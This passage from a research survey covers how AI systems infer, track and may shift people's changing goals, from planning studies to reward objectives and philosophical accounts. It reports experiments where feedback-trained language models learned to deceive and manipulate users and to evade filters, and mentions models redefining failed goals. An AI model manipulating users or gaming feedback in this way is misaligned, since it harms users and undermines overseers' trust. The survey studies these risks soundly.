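4. It stops once it can achieve everything the person has confirmed along with everything it hasn't yet asked about, or once the person insists on something impossible.

The robot uses a form of goal inference to estimate which items matter. A person who would accept any tea is unlikely to fetch a ladder, so an item that would explain the detour gets a higher probability. Each item's weight is e^(−β × *d*), where *d* is the difference in length between the person's plan and the shortest plan that would achieve both the stated goal and that item. If the person's plan has eight steps and β = 1, an item that requires all eight has a weight of 1, and one that requires only five has a weight of about 0.05. Wanting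 good leaves and wanting to use the ladder would both explain the detour, so the robot has to ask the person. In this example it asked 4.2 questions on average.

Another reason to ask about particular items is that people can often answer a question about something they would never have mentioned, just as the MBA students recognised goals they had left off their own lists. A general question like "Is that all you want?" would fail, because nobody thinks to specify that tea should contain water.

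Mechergui and Sreedharan tested the algorithm on 25 standard planning problems, such as stacking blocks and delivering packages. They removed one part of each goal to make the request incomplete, and deleted some of the rules to simulate a person who misunderstood the problem. In 13 problems the algorithm needed no questions, because it could achieve everything the person expected. In another it asked about 29 of 55 items, but on the block-stacking problems it still asked about 90% of the items.

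The people in these tests were simulated and always answered correctly. The larger limitation is that the robot starts with an accurate copy of the person's mistaken model. With real people, learning that model is most of the difficulty. For the kidney tool, someone would have to find out, probably by talking to patients, that they count their wait from the start of dialysis.

### What people leave out of the picture

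A person's view of a problem can be incomplete without being wrong, because nobody can think about everything at once. Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, suggest that people build a simplified picture for each task, which they call a construal. A good one includes only the details worth the effort of considering them. The value of a picture *c* is

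value(*c*) = *U*(plan made with *c*) − number of details in *c*,

where *U* is how well the plan works in the real world, not in the picture. Suppose each step of a walk costs one point, the best route takes 10 steps, and a plan that overlooks a certain wall takes 14. A picture with the wall in it is worth −10 − 1 = −11, and one without it is worth −14, so the wall is worth including. Adding a second wall that affects nothing would lower the value to −12.

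Ho and colleagues tested this with 161 people, who each moved a dot through 12 mazes with seven obstacles each. After each maze, people rated how aware they had been of every obstacle. They tended to report being aware of the obstacles that they should include according to the formula, and much less aware of the rest. In another experiment, the formula also predicted which obstacles people remembered, including important ones far from the best path.

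To check whether some obstacles were just more eye-catching, the researchers showed other people the same patterns without asking them to plan, and had a third group follow a trail of crumbs along the original participants' paths. Neither group's memories fully explained those of the planners. The researchers also compared their formula with ten rival predictors, such as an obstacle's distance from the start. For each of nine measures of what people noticed or remembered, removing the formula's predictions worsened the statistical fit the most or second most.

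This is the best evidence in this area about how real people see a problem, although it comes from small mazes in which everything was visible or could be revealed by moving the mouse. It also doesn't explain how people find a good picture of the problem. The researchers' program checked every combination of obstacles. Seven obstacles have 128 combinations, and checking them all would soon become impossible for larger problems. *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning* (Chen, Cheyette and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that needs less computation, in which people imagine moving, look where the imagined path leads, and add objects as they become relevant. The paper's model makes useful predictions while keeping track of only a few objects.

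Goals are harder to infer when people simplify the problem in their minds. The nurse may take the long route because she never considered the bridge, which is different from believing it is closed. What people notice also depends on what they want. Someone hurrying home has more reason than someone who loves the park to find out whether the bridge is open, so the earlier table's assumption that goal and belief are independent is probably wrong. When a person's goal changes, details they had ignored can become important, so their picture of the problem may change too.

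Fourati and colleagues cite two studies that describe changes like these over longer design projects. Maher and Poon (1996) modelled the problem and the solution as developing together, and Dorst and Cross (2001) found that designers repeatedly reframed the problem as their solutions took shape. A committee drafting a kidney ranking might stop asking how to weigh waiting time and start asking why waits differ between regions. This overlaps with target emergence, but the committee's view of the problem could change while its standard of fairness stayed the same. The design studies describe a common pattern but don't show how to predict which new problem people will see, so a system that relies on a list of problems drawn up at the start would miss some.

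### Noticing a change of goal

A system that assumes goals are fixed will be slow to detect when a person changes goals partway through a task. Suppose a kitchen robot has watched someone make a smoothie and assigns that goal a probability of 99.9%, with 0.1% for a fruit parfait. The person then puts yogurt in a glass, which has a 2% chance if they are making a smoothie and a 50% chance if they are making a parfait. If the robot assumes the goal is fixed, the parfait's probability rises only to about 2%. If it allows a 10% chance of a switch at each step, the probability rises to about 74%.

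A system that allows for switches must also decide what to do with the evidence from before the switch. Chopping fruit is useful for both recipes, but switching on the blender isn't. In *I've Changed My Mind* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2025), the robot keeps several possible subsets of the person's past actions. As long as at least one subset fits a known recipe, the robot assumes the goal is unchanged. When none fits, it infers a switch and looks for earlier actions that could belong to the new recipe, favouring those common to many recipes. It then does widely useful jobs itself, leaving the person with the steps that reveal what they are making.

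Ghose and colleagues simulated all 870 ways of switching between 30 recipes. When the simulated cook changed goals, their method settled on the right recipe sooner and wasted fewer steps than an earlier method that updates its probabilities much as in the yogurt example. Both results held when the cook made a mistake 10% of the time. They also tried the method on a physical robot, with one of the researchers as the cook, and it detected the switch from smoothie to parfait when the yogurt went into the glass. Because the researcher had planned the switch, it is still unknown how well the method detects real people's changes of mind.

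The method also needs a complete list of recipes and many of the ways to make each one. A cook who invents a dish would look like someone who keeps changing their mind. If a cook still wants a smoothie but puts yogurt in a glass because they think the blender is broken, the robot might treat this as a change of goal and start fetching oatmeal for a parfait. To avoid this, the robot would have to consider changes of belief as well as changes of goal, but the two can produce exactly the same actions.

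It is hard to measure how often a system gets this right. Molinaro and colleagues point out that researchers rarely have a record of people's true goals to check against, and that people's own reports are imperfect when their goals are incomplete or still developing. They suggest that systems present inferred goals as candidates for people to correct. Ghose and colleagues designed their robot for places where talking is difficult, such as a noisy building site, but in a quiet kitchen it could ask the person whether the blender works.

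## Which goals should a system serve when a person's goals change?

Alice has health problems, so she asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse if she later asks for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to ignore those instructions and order fast food. A kitchen robot has to infer when a cook's goal changes, but Alice has announced the change, so the remaining question is which of her two requests the assistant should follow.

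*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) begins with this example and then makes it harder. In the harder version, developers trained the assistant to maximise Alice's future satisfaction. During training, it learned that soothing her worries about her health made her more satisfied than constantly encouraging her to eat well. Alice ends up eating badly and approves of the outcome, although she would have been horrified by it when she first asked for help.

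### Putting changeable goals into the model

Researchers usually describe a reinforcement learning task as a Markov decision process, or MDP, which has four parts:

- *S* is the set of states the world can be in.
- *A* is the set of actions the system can take.
- *T*(*s*′ | *s*, *a*) is the probability that taking action *a* in state *s* leads to state *s*′.
- *R*(*s*, *a*, *s*′) is the reward for that step.

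A policy, written π, is a rule for choosing actions. The best policy has the highest expected total reward over a horizon of *H* steps. There is only one reward function, so there is only one standard for "best".

A Dynamic Reward MDP adds a set Θ of "cognitive states" that the person could be in. Each cognitive state θ includes everything that affects how the person judges a step, such as their goals, beliefs and mood, and has its own reward function *R*_θ. The transition rule becomes *T*(*s*′, θ′ | *s*, θ, *a*), so an action can change the person as well as the world.

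The same step can now have several rewards. Alice might have given a fast-food order −10 when she first asked for help and 5 today, and the model doesn't determine which number counts. A designer could treat Alice's state of mind as one more fact about the world and add up the rewards as usual, but that would already be a choice about which rewards count, since it would normally mean judging each step by what she wanted at the time.

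Carroll and colleagues call a situation "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best according to every reward function the person could come to have. If one policy is best according to all of them, the designer can use it. Otherwise, someone has to decide which reward functions should count.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, a system can either show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows him the theories, he becomes a believer. If it leaves him alone, he goes back to being a sceptic. Bob judges the two actions like this:

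| | Leave him alone | Show him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Bob as a sceptic | 10 | −100 |
| Bob as a believer | −100 | 100 |

When Bob is a sceptic, he never wants to see this material, even if he later becomes a believer, but when he is a believer, he always wants to see it, even if he later stops believing. No policy is best by both standards, so the situation is normatively ambiguous.

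What Carroll and colleagues call the real-time reward objective scores each step of a policy by Bob's goals at that step. Suppose he starts as a sceptic. The first conspiracy theory scores −100, and each later one scores 100 because he now believes. Over two steps the total is 0, compared with 20 for leaving him alone. Over three steps it is 100, compared with 30, and the gap keeps growing. For any horizon longer than two steps, the best policy under this objective is to turn Bob into a believer.

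The initial-reward objective judges every step by the goals Bob had at the start. These are the totals for three steps:

| | Real-time reward, Bob starts as a sceptic | Initial reward, Bob starts as a sceptic | Initial reward, Bob starts as a believer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always leave him alone | 30 | 30 | −300 |
| Always show him conspiracy theories | 100 | −300 | 300 |

If Bob starts as a sceptic, optimizing initial reward protects him from being converted. If he is already a believer when the system first learns his goals, the best policy under initial reward is to keep him a believer. Even if he later became a sceptic by chance, the system would convert him back, because it would still judge outcomes by his old goals. This is an example of lock-in, in which a system preserves an earlier set of goals and hinders later change. Retraining the system on Bob's latest goals might not help,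 since he would probably still be a believer and would ask for the same treatment.

Carroll and colleagues give a second example, with exactly the same numbers, that casts doubt on the intuition that the sceptic is the real Bob. Diana is tired and scrolling on her phone, and an AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or leave her alone. She hates being nudged when she is tired, but once she has exercised, she wants the trainer to nudge her, even at times when she won't feel like it.

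Many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana but wouldn't want the system to convert Bob. The rewards and transitions are identical in the two cases, so no rule based only on them can allow the first and forbid the second. Carroll and colleagues partly agree with the objection that the model leaves out whatever makes the cases different, but they doubt that anyone could get all the relevant information from people and turn it into rewards.

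### Eight objectives

To say that a system influenced someone, you need to know what would have happened otherwise. Carroll and colleagues compare each policy with one that does nothing. In their definition, an objective creates an influence incentive if every best policy makes the person's goals develop differently than they would under the do-nothing policy. This includes influence that is only a side effect.

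The table compares eight objectives by showing what each would lead a system to do over three or more steps if Bob starts as a sceptic and Diana starts out tired. It also includes Derek, whose case is adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he isn't pursuing it. An assistant could motivate him to pursue it, but he would hate being a poet.

| Objective | How it judges each step | Bob | Derek | Diana |
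|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | By the person's goals at that step | Converts him | Leaves him alone | Nudges her |
| Final reward | By their goals at the end | Converts him | Pushes him into poetry | Nudges her |
| Initial reward | By their goals at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Leaves her alone |
| Natural shifts reward | By the goals they would have had by then without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Leaves her alone |
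| Constrained real-time reward | By their goals at that step, but the system may not alter how their goals develop | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |
| Myopic reward | By their current goals, ignoring all later steps | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry | Leaves her alone |
| Privileged reward | By one set of goals that the designer picks | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick | Depends on the pick |
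| ParetoUD | By every set of goals they could have, none of which may do worse than if the system did nothing | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone | Leaves her alone |

**Real-time reward** is appealing because the person living through a moment seems best placed to judge it. However, a system that maximizes it converts Bob, and can even influence people in ways they never want. Suppose someone rates being left alone at 5 points and being influenced at 0, but after being influenced rates them at 25 and 20. In both states, they would rather be left alone. Over three steps, leaving them alone earns 15 points, but influencing them twice and then leaving them alone earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The objective treats points from different states of mind as if they were on the same scale, which many philosophers and economists dispute.

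**Final reward** relies on hindsight. People often understand their choices better afterwards, as when an adult is grateful for piano lessons they resented as a child. But the system can influence what the person will value when they look back. A system maximizing final reward would convert Bob even if it had only one step, because he would end up a believer and give that step 100 points instead of 10.

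**Initial reward** seems to remove the incentive to change people, since their later goals don't affect the score. But it can lock Bob into his initial goals, and it can also lead the system to change people, as in Derek's case. To satisfy his initial ambition, the system makes him a poet and then keeps encouraging him while he gives every step a reward of −10.

**Natural shifts reward** lets the standard move beyond people's initial goals as they mature. It still fails Derek because he would go on wanting to be a poet if the system did nothing, so the system is still scored by that ambition. It also gives no credit for helping people develop better goals than they would have reached alone.

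**Constrained real-time reward** rules out any policy that would change how the person's goals develop. This protects Bob and Derek, but it also prevents the system from nudging Diana. A therapy chatbot or a tutor might be unable to do its job under this rule, because its purpose is often to change people.

**Myopic reward** counts only the next step, so the later reward from converting Bob doesn't affect the system's choices. But some influence brings immediate reward. Clickbait gets a click now and leaves the reader disillusioned with the recommendations. A system with a longer horizon could account for that disillusionment and avoid clickbait, which was one reason YouTube explored longer horizons.

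**Privileged reward** works well if the designer picks the right goals. For a general-purpose assistant, the designer would have to choose goals for millions of people, on every subject they might raise. Even a sensible choice can go wrong. For example, a designer who chose Derek's ambition would make him miserable.

### Why the Pareto rule so often recommends doing nothing

Carroll and colleagues propose ParetoUD themselves. The "UD" stands for unambiguous desirability. Let EU_θ(π) be the total reward that policy π can expect when judged by θ throughout. A policy is unambiguously desirable if

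EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(doing nothing) for every θ the person could reach.

The system picks a Pareto efficient policy from those that pass, meaning that no other passing policy is at least as good by every θ and better by at least one. Nobody has to compare points between states of mind, because the system compares policies separately under each θ.

The rule does allow some influence. For example, Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher, and an assistant could persuade Taylor to do either. The undecided Taylor, the future cook and the future teacher don't agree on which career is best, but they all agree that staying undecided is worst. The rule therefore allows the assistant to encourage either career.

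Most cases are less convenient. Doing nothing always passes the first test, because the test compares each policy with doing nothing. Any other policy must be at least as good as doing nothing in the view of every person you might become. The sceptical Bob rates being shown one conspiracy theory 110 points below being left alone, which rules it out, however much he would enjoy it as a believer. The more ways a system has of changing someone, the more possible versions of that person must approve what it does. *Constructive Alignment* predicts that ParetoUD would often recommend inaction for this reason. Carroll and colleagues accept that the rule is very conservative, and suggest that if only inaction passes, developers should ask whether to build the system at all.

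It isn't always clear what "doing nothing" means, either. For a social media feed, it could mean showing posts in chronological order, showing them at random, or having no feed. Researchers have used all three as baselines, and a policy might pass against one but fail against another.

### What current systems come closest to

Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning come closest to real-time reward, because each click reflects what the user wants at that moment. Carroll and colleagues consider a simple case in which a person has two possible sets of goals and can't return to the old ones after changing. They prove that if the highest achievable average reward per step is greater after the change than without it, the best policy over a long enough horizon is to influence the person to change.

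Most recommenders in use plan only one step ahead, so they are closer to optimizing myopic reward, but they may still account for some longer-term effects. In 2016, YouTube's system chose each video partly by predicting how long the whole viewing session would last. Repeatedly retraining such a system on the results of its own recommendations can, in theory, produce the same policy as long-term planning.

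RLHF is closest to final reward, because raters judge an answer after reading it, when it may already have flattered or misled them. If you treat the whole answer as a single action, RLHF looks more like myopic reward. A chatbot trained on long simulated conversations with a fixed reward model would be closer to initial reward. For example, if a therapy user endorsed unhealthy ways of thinking at the start, the chatbot might keep encouraging them even though the user would otherwise have come to question them.

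These comparisons are loose because they assume, among other things, that a system can tell a person's state of mind and that people's minds change in similar ways. In ordinary RLHF, the rater usually isn't the user, so the system's incentive is to influence the rater.

**Experiments on language models** have since shown that training on feedback can teach a model to exploit the people who give it. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, to earn a thumbs-up from simulated users. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training:

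- In therapy-style conversations, the model learned to encourage users who wanted to take drugs, steal or be violent.
- When a booking failed, it learned to say that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of travelling.
- When users were unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking, it learned to leave out the risks and make them more likely to go ahead.
- When users asked about politics, it learned to agree strongly with even their most extreme views.

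In another version of the therapy experiment, only 2% of the simulated users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them and behaved well with almost everyone else. Standard tests for flattery and toxic language showed no difference between this model and the original. Adding safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Having another model filter out bad conversations helped in some settings, but in the booking task the trained model switched from lying to subtler ways of discouraging the user.

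The users' feedback came from other language models, not real people. The researchers also admit that the smoking scenario, in which users who went ahead had a good time and gave higher ratings afterwards, was unrealistic. It is still the closest of the four scenarios to Bob's case, because the model changed what an undecided person chose to do. In the other three, the model mostly lied to users or went along with what they already wanted. The experiments are therefore strong evidence that a model will game feedback if it can, but weaker evidence that it will learn to change people's goals. Planning further ahead might make that more likely, but when Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, the training was too unstable to tell.

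Evidence also suggests that the timing of feedback matters. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) points out that developers usually collect preferences from single interactions, when an AI that seeks a relationship with its user is most appealing. It found that users could grow to like more functional models. A company that asked users about their preferences only on the first day would therefore train for something they later wanted less.

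### Lock-in across a whole society

If millions of people use assistants that have learned their past values, whole societies might become slower to change. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, built a mathematical model of this at Google DeepMind. Each person has values *V*, and their assistant has an estimate of those values, *M*. Three things happen at each step:

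1. The assistant's estimate moves a fraction λ of the way towards the person's values.
2. The person's values move a fraction α of the way towards the assistant's estimate, because they rely on it.
3. The person's values also move a fraction *w* of the way towards *E*, the values that would suit current conditions best.

The full model also includes the influence of friends and some random exploration. If we leave those out and let conditions change at a steady speed *v*, the equations imply that the person's values eventually trail behind *E* by

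*v*(1 + α/λ) / *w*.

With *v* = 0.01 and both *w* and λ at 0.1, the gap is 0.1 if the assistant has no influence and triples to 0.3 if α is 0.2. An assistant that updates its estimate faster would reduce the gap.

People in the model trust an assistant that matches their values, whether or not those values still suit the world. A person and an assistant can therefore both fail to keep up as the world changes, and the person may not notice. Tomašev and colleagues call this a trust trap.

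The result depends heavily on the assumption that assistants pull people towards their past. The experiments that Tomašev and colleagues cite mostly show AI changing people's views rather than preserving them. In one experiment, which is almost the reverse of Bob's story, short conversations with an AI reduced people's belief in conspiracy theories by 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. The model also assumes that some set of values suits each situation best, although the researchers say they don't mean this as an ethical claim.

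*The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) uses "lock-in" differently, to mean a whole population becoming confident in false beliefs because people and models learn from each other. It found that the range of concepts in real chatbot conversations narrowed around the release of new model versions, which it describes as partial support for the hypothesis. People might discuss a narrower range of ideas for other reasons, and the finding doesn't show that anyone's goals became fixed.

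Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, uses the term "performative target shift" for the general problem that a system's actions can change the values by which people will later judge it. For instance, widespread use of AI agents might make people more willing to let AI act independently, and the same agents would then seem better aligned. Großmann argues that any test of alignment should use a target fixed in advance. That would stop a system from passing by changing the judges' values, but if developers also trained the system on that target and never revised it, they would risk locking in people's earliest goals.

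### Which Alice has authority?

Philosophers were arguing about changing goals long before anyone had an AI assistant. Their theories are mostly about what a person should choose for themselves, so they need some adapting to Alice's assistant. It also matters why she now wants fast food. Here are three possible reasons:

- It is late, she is hungry, and she will probably regret it tomorrow.
- Her doctor has told her that her health problem has cleared up.
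- The assistant has spent months soothing her worries because contented users give it better ratings.

**Alice's past goals** might have authority because she asked the assistant to hold her to them. The economist Thomas Schelling wrote about people who enforce rules on themselves, and people often ask someone else to help. That works well when it is clear which self is right, as with a smoker who wants to quit. But if the assistant always followed her past goals, no change would be legitimate unless she had allowed for it in advance. She would have to keep dieting even after her doctor said she could stop.

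**Alice's present goals** take priority under what Parfit called the present-aim theory, which says it is rational to act on your current aims without giving special weight to future ones. Carroll and colleagues compare this to initial reward. The comparison works best if the system makes a new plan whenever Alice's aims change, because otherwise it would keep serving aims she no longer has. On this view, a new goal counts as soon as she has it, without any test of legitimacy, so the assistant should order the food even if it created her wish for it.

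Parfit contrasted this with the self-interest theory, according to which people should put their long-term good ahead of what they want now. A change in Alice's goals is then legitimate if it makes her life go better. The assistant could then refuse her late-night order, but someone has to decide what "better" means. If Alice is happier eating what she likes, her doctor and her friends might disagree about whether her life has improved.

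**Her future goals** matter more on another view, but the philosopher L. A. Paul has shown why they are hard to use. In *Transformative Experience* (2014), she argues that some experiences, such as having a child, change both what people know and what they care about, so people can't properly judge those experiences beforehand. Tomašev and colleagues draw on Paul's work to argue that holding people to their current values could keep them from having such experiences. Carroll and colleagues summarise Paul's position as saying that there is no rational basis for decisions that change the self.

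Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein later proposed that a nudge, an attempt to steer people's choices, is legitimate if it leaves them better off by their own judgment. This test handles the late-night order well because Alice's regret counts against it. But the months of soothing pass the test because she is now content. The test has the same weakness as final reward, since people who have been successfully manipulated always judge the result favorably.

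**All of her goals** count for the philosopher Richard Pettigrew. In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), he argues that people should give a weight to each of their past, present and future selves and choose the option with the highest weighted average. Suppose we score Alice's options like this:

| | Weight | Refuse the order | Place the order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice when she first asked for help | 0.2 | 10 | −10 |
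| Alice now | 0.5 | −4 | 6 |
| Alice next year | 0.3 | 5 | −2 |
| **Weighted average** | | **1.5** | **0.4** |

With these weights, the assistant should refuse. If we change them to 0.1, 0.7 and 0.2, refusing scores −0.8 and ordering scores 2.8, so it should order. The theory's answer therefore depends heavily on the weights. Carroll and colleagues point out that it is unclear how people would choose them, and that anyone who reconsidered them at every decision might never stick to a plan. Paul was not convinced by the theory either. Another problem is that an assistant could raise the average by making next year's Alice easier to please.

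Pettigrew has a stricter test for nudges: people should agree both before and after that the nudge was good for them. He asks for their overall judgement, not just what they want at that moment, and this judgement gives some weight to what they value at other times. ParetoUD extends this idea to longer series of actions. The soothing fails the test because the earlier Alice would have objected. Her doctor's news probably passes, since she only went on the diet for her health. However, the test also rejects changes that people would have refused beforehand but come to value, and these are the changes that interest Paul.

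A system could also serve **the goals Alice would endorse on reflection**. *Constructive Alignment*'s test is whether people would still support the whole course of events by the standards they hold at the end, though it adds separate limits on manipulation. Other proposals appeal to an ideal self. The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed in 2004 that AI should aim for what people would want if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished to be. On this view, a change in Alice's goals is legitimate if it brings them closer to what her ideal self would want. That self might well decide that an occasional burger is fine, but nobody can ask, because she is hypothetical.

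The views give quite different answers about whether Alice's new wish should count.

| Who or what has authority | Late-night hunger | Good news from the doctor | Months of soothing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her past goals | No | No | No |
| Her present goals | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Her long-run interests | Probably not | Yes | Not if her health suffers |
| Her own judgement afterwards | Not if she regrets it | Yes | Yes |
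| A weighted average of her selves | Depends on the weights | Depends on the weights | Depends on the weights |
| Agreement before and after | No | Probably | No |
| Her fully informed self | Probably not | Probably | Probably not |

Requiring Alice's agreement both before and after a change gives the most sensible answers here if the assistant's only job is to avoid changing her in ways she would object to, but it would be a poor rule for a teacher.

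Keswani and colleagues reach a similar view about the people who judged pairs of kidney patients. They argue that AI should follow "legitimate" changes in someone's moral preferences, such as a shift towards a more considered view, but may need to ignore others, such as a change that happens because the person has stopped weighing all the information. Ignoring a legitimate change would give people good reason to trust the system less.

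An assistant needs to know why Alice changed her mind to apply any test like this, and it can't learn that from her order for fast food. If the assistant caused the change, asking her whether she is happy with it won't establish whether it should serve her new goal. Someone would need a record of what she wanted before the soothing began.

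## How can a system be designed to expect changes in goals?

If Alice's assistant had kept a dated note of her first request, someone could compare what she wanted then with what she wants now. Most designs that allow for changing goals start with a record like this, but they differ in what they store, what prompts an update and who has to approve it.

### Keeping goals where people can see them

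Molinaro and colleagues propose keeping an explicit record of the goals of people who work with AI. The record would link small tasks to the larger aims behind them, and mark which goals the person has endorsed and which the system has only inferred. The system would then summarize a report differently for someone preparing for a meeting than for someone drafting a proposal. It would suggest goals based on the person's documents and messages, and the person would accept, rewrite or reject them. Neither could build the record well alone, because people forget goals that matter to them and the system lacks information about some of their priorities.

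People may also be more committed to a goal if they wrote it. In the study that compared self-set goals with AI-written ones, people acted more on the goals they had set themselves because they felt more ownership of them. This matters more for Alice, who has to carry out her eating goal herself, than for a kidney ranking, where software carries out the goal whoever wrote it.

In **alignment dialogues**, a system asks users about their goals directly. In an example from *AI Alignment Dialogues* (Chen, Tielman and colleagues, 2023), John tells a support agent that he doesn't like his exercise schedule. The agent asks whether he has lost his motivation. He says he just wants more variety, and the agent adds swimming. A system that only watched John might have acted on the wrong guess, because people skip sessions both when they are bored and when they have given up. Chen and colleagues presented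 sample dialogues to focus groups, which can show how people react to the idea but not whether such conversations keep a system's goals up to date.

**HAI-Co²** treats the goal as something that a person and a machine build together. Dutta, Kaufman and colleagues (2024), in *Problem Solving Through Human-AI Preference-Based Cooperation*, designed it for experts working on complex problems, such as writing software. The system keeps a draft solution and a separate preference model, which scores possible drafts. The work goes roughly like this:

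1. The expert describes the problem in general terms, and the system produces a draft.
2. The expert gives instructions, ranks alternatives or edits the draft.
3. The system uses these responses to update the preference model.
4. It looks for a change that would improve the draft's score, and the cycle repeats.

Dutta and colleagues acknowledge that this lets the system manipulate the objective, and mention language models that failed at a goal and redefined it to be easier. They suggest that the user's preferences should prevail in any conflict. That wouldn't protect Bob, the sceptic whom a system turns into a conspiracy theorist, because he and the system would then agree. They also suggest a second "monitor" agent that alerts the expert to changes in the objective that the first agent didn't clearly communicate. This might help Bob, but HAI-Co² is still only a proposal, and they simply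 stipulate that the first agent can't manipulate the monitor.

**Branch and compare** separates exploring a goal from adopting it. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) describes a system that keeps following its authorised goal while people work on alternative versions. They use simulations or prototypes to see what each version would lead to, and can reject them all. If they prefer one, they record their reasons and take it to whoever has the authority to approve it. The running system changes only after approval.

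Existing tools support parts of this approach. Google's What-If Tool lets people change how heavily false alarms count relative to missed cases and see how a model's decisions would change. LangGraph, a toolkit for building agents, lets developers copy an agent's saved state and continue from it in a different direction, although the agent may then repeat real actions it has already taken. Zhu and colleagues have examined their full approach only in hypothetical cases that they analysed themselves.

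*DoubleAgents* (Long, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that people have used, built to invite seminar speakers by email. It stores rules in plain language, email templates and a list of situations in which it must stop. When the organiser edits a draft, the system applies the edit to later emails. When a speaker asks for something that no rule covers, it stops and asks the organiser. In one example, a professor wants to present over Zoom, the organiser allows it, and the system adds a rule so that it won't have to ask again. This saves time, but an exception made for one professor now applies to every speaker.

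In a test with 100 messages, the system was 93% accurate at judging whether a message needed the organiser's decision. Without access to the rules, its accuracy was at most 88%. Ten people then tried the system in a simulation over two days. Their reported reliance on it rose from 4.9 to 5.75 out of 7, and their comfort with letting it send emails by itself rose from about 3 to 4.3. They became no more comfortable with letting it send emails that clarified something unexpected.

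The study had no comparison group, so familiarity alone might explain these increases. More reliance also isn't always good. One participant had begun to skim the other features because the system flagged problems, but the system still misjudged 7 of the 100 test messages. Two organisers also used DoubleAgents for three real events, over periods of 4 to 12 days. They kept control of every action and had to keep adjusting the rules for situations the simulations hadn't covered.

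| Design | What it stores | What prompts an update | Who approves it | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goal record | Linked goals, marked as endorsed or inferred | The person's own statements, or the system's inferences | The person | Proposal only |
| Alignment dialogue | A model of the user's goals and values | A complaint, or behaviour that doesn't fit the model | The user, in conversation | Focus groups on sample dialogues |
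| HAI-Co² | A draft and a preference model | Each instruction, ranking or edit | No separate approval, but the user prevails in conflicts | Proposal only |
| Branch and compare | The authorised goal, the alternatives and people's reasons | People's wish to explore | Whoever has authority over the goal | Hypothetical cases |
| DoubleAgents | Rules, templates and reasons to stop | Edits, and cases that no rule covers | The organiser | Ten people in a simulation, and three real events |

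### Training a model to help people find their goals

Researchers have also trained language models to draw out what users want. Ordinary RLHF rewards one answer at a time, which favours answering immediately over asking a question. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) instead rewarded each reply for how the conversation went afterwards. A second language model simulated a user with a hidden goal and continued the conversation for a few turns. The reply received a higher reward if the conversation ended in a good result, stayed short and was rated engaging by a judge model.

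*DiscoverLLM* is for users who can't answer a clarifying question because they don't yet know what they want. Its simulated user has a tree of goals, in which "includes an animal" might lead to "includes a pet" and then to "includes a cat". The user can mention only the goals discovered so far. If the user has discovered "includes a pet" but not "includes a cat", asking what type of pet doesn't help, but showing a draft with a cat does. The model earns one point for each goal it helps the user discover, minus a length penalty of up to one point.

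Both projects started with small models of about 8 billion parameters. They compared the trained versions with the original model and with the original model prompted to ask questions or help users explore. These are the results with simulated users:

| Test | Original model | Prompted | Trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| CollabLLM: similarity to the target document | 32.2 | 35.0 | 36.8 |
| CollabLLM: coding problems passed | 9.3% | 11.0% | 13.0% |
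| CollabLLM: maths problems solved | 11.0% | 12.5% | 16.5% |
| DiscoverLLM: goals discovered, stories | 35.2% | 39.0% | 45.2% |
| DiscoverLLM: goals discovered, articles | 40.7% | 41.3% | 48.2% |
| DiscoverLLM: goals discovered, drawings | 47.0% | 47.0% | 48.7% |

The DiscoverLLM percentages leave out goals that every model uncovered and goals that none did. The gains depended on the starting model. The figures above are for Qwen3-8B, but with Llama-3.1-8B the best of the trained versions scored 49.0% on articles, compared with 49.1% for the original. CollabLLM scored slightly below the original Llama model on all three DiscoverLLM tests, because it mostly asked questions that these simulated users couldn't answer.

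The results with real people are less clear. In a study of 201 people writing documents, CollabLLM increased satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced their time by 10.4%. In DiscoverLLM's study of 75 people, 84% of those who used the trained model rated the interaction at least 8 out of 10, compared with 80% for the original model and 72% for the prompted one. If the three groups were the same size, the difference between 84% and 80% is one person.

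A model that asks more questions may also ask more unnecessary ones. On a separate test, CollabLLM asked for clarification in 53% of ambiguous cases, compared with 16% for the original model. But it also failed to answer directly in 28% of clear cases, compared with 10% for the original. Some users in the study by Wu and colleagues complained that CollabLLM made them repeat information.

Neither method trains a model to handle a change of goal. CollabLLM's simulated user has the same hidden goal throughout, and DiscoverLLM's goals can only become more specific. Only 4 of the 75 real conversations contained a genuine reversal, so it seems reasonable to assume that goals won't reverse during a 15-minute writing task, but we can infer little from them about how a patient's views might change over years of dialysis.

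DiscoverLLM's training also can't detect when the assistant steers users' goals. Its simulated users can discover only the goals in a tree that a language model built beforehand from a finished story, article or drawing. A real user might adopt a goal because the assistant suggested it, and the reward doesn't discourage that.

### Limits on how far a system may change people

*Constructive Alignment* assumes that AI systems will inevitably influence what people want, and asks how to keep that influence within limits. It borrows from control theory, the mathematics of steering something that changes over time. Its model has five parts:

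- *x* is the state of the world.
- θ is the person's preferences, in layers that range from passing wants to lasting values.
- *b* is the person's beliefs about the world.
- *a* is the system's action.
- *m* is how the system presents information and options, which its designers decide.

All five affect what happens next:

(*x*′, θ′, *b*′) ~ P(· | *x*, θ, *b*, *a*, *m*).

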